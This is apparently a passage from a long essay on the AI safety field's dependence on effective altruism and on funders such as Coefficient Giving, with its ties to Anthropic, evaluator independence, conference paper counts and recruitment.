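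Opponents have applied the effective altruism label to organisations whether or not those organisations use it. In February 2026, during a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military use of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risks as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". Andreessen and other critics in the industry have money at stake. A pro-AI campaign network backed by investors and executives says it has raised $140 million.

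Some academics who don't have that interest make a related charge. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed objects that philanthropists pay for journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of influential people in AI come from AI safety. A reader could mistake their views for a consensus.

Even so, governments have taken up the field's main concern. In January 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, published the first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries. It treated loss of control over AI as a possibility that experts disagree about. A second edition followed in February 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The same month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's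 theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

The Chinese essay is the most interesting of these because the party has no reason to please effective altruists. It also shows why acceptance of an idea is poor evidence that people trust the community that first promoted it. By 2026 officials could see for themselves what AI systems could do, and might have become worried without reading Bostrom. Governments' hiring decisions are a better sign of trust. For example, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of safety at the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

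Academics have become more welcoming too. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have plenty of students who want to study it. The public's attitude is less clear. Most Americans dislike the way AI is going, but in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, every demographic group ranked threats to human survival last among its concerns about AI. A parent who wants chatbots out of schools may support the same law as an alignment researcher without trusting the researcher.

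### Whether close ties prevent criticism

Daniel Filan, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* that something might seem wrong if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Alignment researchers often have friends, former colleagues or partners at the AI companies they are supposed to scrutinise. Funders have such ties too. Karnofsky, formerly of Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Even Transformer, which has reported on many of these ties, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

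METR itself has many of these connections. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. If close ties reliably kept people quiet, we would expect METR to have been gentle with Anthropic.

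Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

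Access probably made the criticism better, since nobody without it could have made that estimate. It also makes METR's independence more important. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the November estimate. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the estimate, and a sceptical senator who learns about the marriages and former jobs may not want to.

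The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, went further. On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the center released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warned about. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

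The center belongs to the AI safety community and has received millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving, so a shared funder did not prevent this attack either. But its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, so a critic with no ties to Anthropic may still have ties elsewhere.

Both cases are evidence that ties don't silence everyone, but they involve established organisations that could survive Anthropic's displeasure. If a fellow cut a paragraph about Anthropic because she hoped to work there, we would not hear about it. Researchers could look for such caution by giving the same confidential evidence to two teams of evaluators, one with ties to the company and one without, and comparing the faults they report. Disclosing the ties would not be enough to reveal it, just as knowing that a bioethicist advises a drug company doesn't tell readers whether she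 held back criticism.

The financial ties are likely to grow. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and now that the company's shares trade publicly, they and many of its employees could become some of the field's largest donors. The head of a small alignment nonprofit may then have to decide whether to publish a report criticizing Anthropic when donated money from its shares pays her staff.

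## Whether alignment can outlast its founding community

An alignment nonprofit funded by donated Anthropic shares would be in trouble if the shares fell or the donors lost interest, and much of the field depends similarly on one older donor, Coefficient Giving. If effective altruism dissolved next year and Coefficient Giving stopped making grants, some alignment researchers would carry on because a university, a government or a company pays them, but others would be looking for different work within months.

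### Safety papers at three conferences

In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. The model sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It classed 2,328, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

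| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The team then searched the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to one of these groups. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could find had one. The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. Nine papers are a very small base for such multiples, but about 85 percent of the increase came from papers without a link. The team thinks it missed roughly a tenth of the links, which would hardly change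 the result. Its list included Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the growth in papers without a link can't simply be the work of those companies.

It is harder to tell whether the outsiders share the founders' aims. Across all years, 28 percent of the safety papers were about interpretability, 20 percent about training models to behave as people intend, and 25 percent about tricking models or making them harder to trick. Companies want most of this work anyway, because a chatbot that follows instructions and resists abuse is a better product. Only 48 papers, or 2 percent, dealt mainly with scheming, with controlling models that may have the wrong goals, or with models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

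The count probably understates those three topics because it gives each paper only one topic and leaves out the workshop papers, preprints and company reports where much safety research appears. It may also overstate the growth of safety research as a whole, since an author who wrote "robustness" in an abstract in 2020 might write "safety" in 2026 about much the same experiment. The totals by topic also combine papers with and without links. A better test would be to remove the names from a sample of both kinds and ask readers what failure each study was meant to prevent. For now, it seems likely that interpretability would continue at universities without its original supporters, but research on scheming is less secure.

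### Two earlier shocks

The field has already lost one of its largest funders. According to Fortune (2022), Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by September 1, 2022. On November 10, as FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

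AI safety's direct loss was smaller than these totals suggest. Of the $132 million the fund had committed by mid-June, about $20 million was for AI and $34 million for effective altruism itself. But the fund had also given more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to award as grants, with only light screening. They could have backed ideas that a large foundation's staff disliked, but this experiment ended when the fund did.

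Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited applications from people who had lost their grants. It gave $753,162 to help individuals in this group change careers, and it also made grants to organisations. But its own donors had lost money too, because much of their wealth was in Meta shares, which had fallen sharply. Open Philanthropy briefly paused most new grants for reducing long-term risks, ranked nearly all the grants of this kind it had made in the previous 18 months, and raised its standard for funding. It guessed that about 55 percent of the earlier spending would have met the new standard.

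The recovery was quick. In early 2024 Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that over two years its staff had more than doubled and its annual giving to all causes had nearly doubled, to more than $750 million. The number of people working on AI safety also kept growing. But the funder that stepped in had much the same outlook as FTX, its money also came from technology shares, and alignment was now more dependent on a single donor. By contrast, when the Pentagon cut its support for computer science, the National Science Foundation had its own reasons to step in.

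The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, by contrast, had money it couldn't spend. It received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, but much of the grant remained unspent because the philosophy faculty that housed the institute had little capacity to hire people, according to Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, he blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The institute once needed 308 emails to get a small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Many junior researchers left the institute, which had employed about 40 people at its peak. It closed on April 16, 2024, after the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

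The faculty might give a different account, and Sandberg accepts some of the blame. He writes that the institute neglected university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would react to its messages. It also preferred contracts of two or three years, and offered an extension to only about 30 percent of the people it hired. This let it take chances on unusual candidates, but probably left it with few permanent staff who could defend it inside the university.

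Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's subjects survived its closure. Its largest team, which studied how to govern AI, had left Oxford in 2021 and become an independent nonprofit. In its closing statement, the institute noted that AI companies, government agencies and nonprofits now pursue topics that had once struggled at the margins of a single philosophy department. Oxford lost a two-year programme for young researchers and a place where people could work on questions that belonged to no discipline. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* counts the institute among the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world.

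### One very large funder

Coefficient Giving is now far larger than when it absorbed the FTX shock. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The best comparison with other donors comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which counts a slightly different set of grants:

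| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

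By these figures, Coefficient's share of the total would fall from 72 percent to 54 percent. Without the OpenAI Foundation, its share in 2026 would be 62 percent. The foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and it also counts biosecurity and young people's use of AI in this work. Some of the other funders share a donor with Coefficient. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

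Even so, the field would be better able to survive Coefficient's departure than it was a year ago. If the forecasts hold, funders other than Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation will give about $600 million in 2026, more than the table's total for 2025. But Coefficient's grantees are expanding to match its budget. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, about as much as all the other funders with a 2025 figure gave that year combined. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. No other donor in the table could easily take over several grants of this size.

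Coefficient also decides quickly. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute meant to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. ARPA's computing office had similar freedom in the 1960s, with the same drawback that people had few other places to seek funding for ideas its staff disliked. Smaller donors can fund such ideas, but one of the oldest, the Long-Term Future Fund, closed in August 2026. It had given $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, mostly in small grants, and its successor expects to give $4 million in 2026.

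Some organisations have reduced their risk by drawing on several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by AI companies, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But Manifund reports that the company-backed fund appears to be winding down.

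Public funding is still small by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but this includes contributions from foundations and from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for one year of work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Nobody seems to have added up what universities pay professors and students who work on safety. The 804 papers without a link to the field's own organisations suggest that the total is substantial, and universities wouldn't stop paying those salaries if Coefficient stopped its funding.

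### Salaries and shares from AI companies

Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the safety papers in the conference count, OpenAI researchers to 74, and Anthropic researchers to 51. Together, that is at most a tenth of the total. But companies do much of their safety work on unreleased models and never submit it to a conference. If one of them closed its safety team, most of the researchers could find other jobs, but they would lose access to that company's unreleased models.

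Universities learned around 1980 that it is hard to keep people whom companies want to hire. Coefficient encourages its grantees to pay more to compete. This helps researchers stay independent, but it also raises the cost for any funder that might replace Coefficient. Some trainees leave safety altogether. In MATS's career data, about eight alumni work in safety for every one whose job is to make AI more capable, so most stay, at least at first.

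Owning shares complicates the decision to leave a company. Fortune (2026) reported in August that more than 2,500 Anthropic employees stood to gain from the company's public share sale. The company was asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. A researcher who owns many shares has a financial reason to hope this never happens. But once she has sold some of them, she can afford to quit and start a nonprofit, which Coefficient wants more company employees to do.

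The same shares could reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. In January, Fortune (2026) put the wealth of each of Anthropic's seven co-founders at about $3.7 billion. Eighty percent of that, the share they have pledged to give away, comes to

7 × $3.7 billion × 0.80 ≈ $20.7 billion.

A foundation that spent 5 percent of this sum each year would give away about $1 billion, as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The estimate dates from before the company sought a $2 trillion valuation, so the pledges may now be worth far more.

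It is unclear how much of the money Anthropic's staff give away will reach alignment. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* reports that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, and that charities for wild animals are among those hoping to benefit. Many donors may also let Coefficient Giving decide what to fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient has set up funds that other people can join, and seeks donors who give more than $250,000 a year. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that in 2025 it directed over $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If Anthropic's staff give this way, the field will have many more donors but hardly any more people deciding what to fund.

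These donors' wealth also depends largely on one company, as Bankman-Fried's did. That wealth would shrink fastest if investors lost faith in AI, or if Anthropic stopped building AI because it was too dangerous. Some funders already limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis accepts no funding from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient says that when it invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in AI policy.

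### Leaving effective altruism behind

Besides providing money, the founding community gave people a reason to work on problems that nobody else would pay them to study. In 2025 and 2026 its members argued about whether AI safety still needed that motivation. 80,000 Hours, which once helped people choose between many causes, had made AI its focus, and some student groups had taken neutral names and dropped most of the moral philosophy.

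The case for separating AI safety from effective altruism is mainly about recruitment. An engineer who wants to study deceptive chatbots may not want to hear about factory farming first. One person at an effective altruism conference in London in 2023 had done an AI safety fellowship, but hadn't known that such events covered AI safety until someone suggested going. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, had earlier called for AI safety to have its own movement, partly for effective altruism's sake. Campaigns against poverty and for animals existed before effective altruism, but AI safety developed largely within it and threatened to dominate it.

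In a partly fictionalised account, a critic of the change described a retreat of about 25 people at which only three or four were vegetarian or vegan. Before 2023, the critic would have expected about 70 percent. The critic took this as a sign that fewer newcomers thought hard about how to do good, although diet has little to do with the ability to test a model. The critic had also met graduates of BlueDot's course who seemed unaware that anyone worried about human extinction.

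Organisations that seek influence in order to prevent a catastrophe may lose sight of that purpose. A policy institute might begin with small, respectable questions so that officials will listen when it matters. It hires experts in those questions, the staff who cared most about extinction gradually leave, and ten years later the remaining staff have excellent contacts but no wish to use them for the original purpose. A milder version of this happened in genetic toxicology, when concern about cancer displaced the founders' concern for future generations.

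An 80,000 Hours staff member, writing in a personal capacity, added that advanced AI will raise moral questions with no established answers, such as whether AI systems should have rights. People who only know how to carry out an existing research plan may not notice when the plan stops making sense. The same writer thought a community that rewards people for doing right can help them resist the money and power around AI. Effective altruism's record here is mixed, as Bankman-Fried was one of its best-known members.

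The conference papers give the critics some support. Many newcomers have gone into interpretability and training methods, but only nine papers were mainly about control and two about the welfare of AI systems. This could also be because those topics are new. A better test would follow recruits from neutral and effective altruist programmes for three years and compare how many choose problems that companies and conferences don't reward. A higher rate among the effective altruist recruits would be a reason to keep some programmes that teach people to compare causes, but not to label every organisation effective altruist. The critic of the retreat agrees that not everyone has to advertise where their ideas came from.

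### When AI does the research

A field also needs beginners if it is to last, and AI can increasingly do the work that beginners used to learn on. In a 2026 online discussion, one participant guessed that perhaps half of those who started in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI's ability to do research, and so would already spend less on early training. A grantmaker replied that some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved, so only programmes for much younger people look doubtful. Others pointed out that AI tools help newcomers learn faster, and that policy and communications work should be less affected.

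Funders are still investing in recruitment. Coefficient wrote in September that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Manifund reports that BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November, nearly all of them in 2026. BlueDot also offers up to $200,000 to people who switch careers. These decisions suggest what funders expect, but they are weak evidence that beginners will remain useful, because Coefficient and BlueDot have long believed in recruitment.

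Coefficient is also encouraging grantees to spend more on computing. Suppose a nonprofit has $1 million a year for junior staff, enough to employ five people at a total cost of $200,000 each. It could instead employ two and spend the other $600,000 on AI agents that write code and run experiments. It could well produce more papers, but three fewer people would be learning to tell when a result is wrong. It would also depend on the companies whose models it studies to do much of its research, and they could raise the price or cut off its access.
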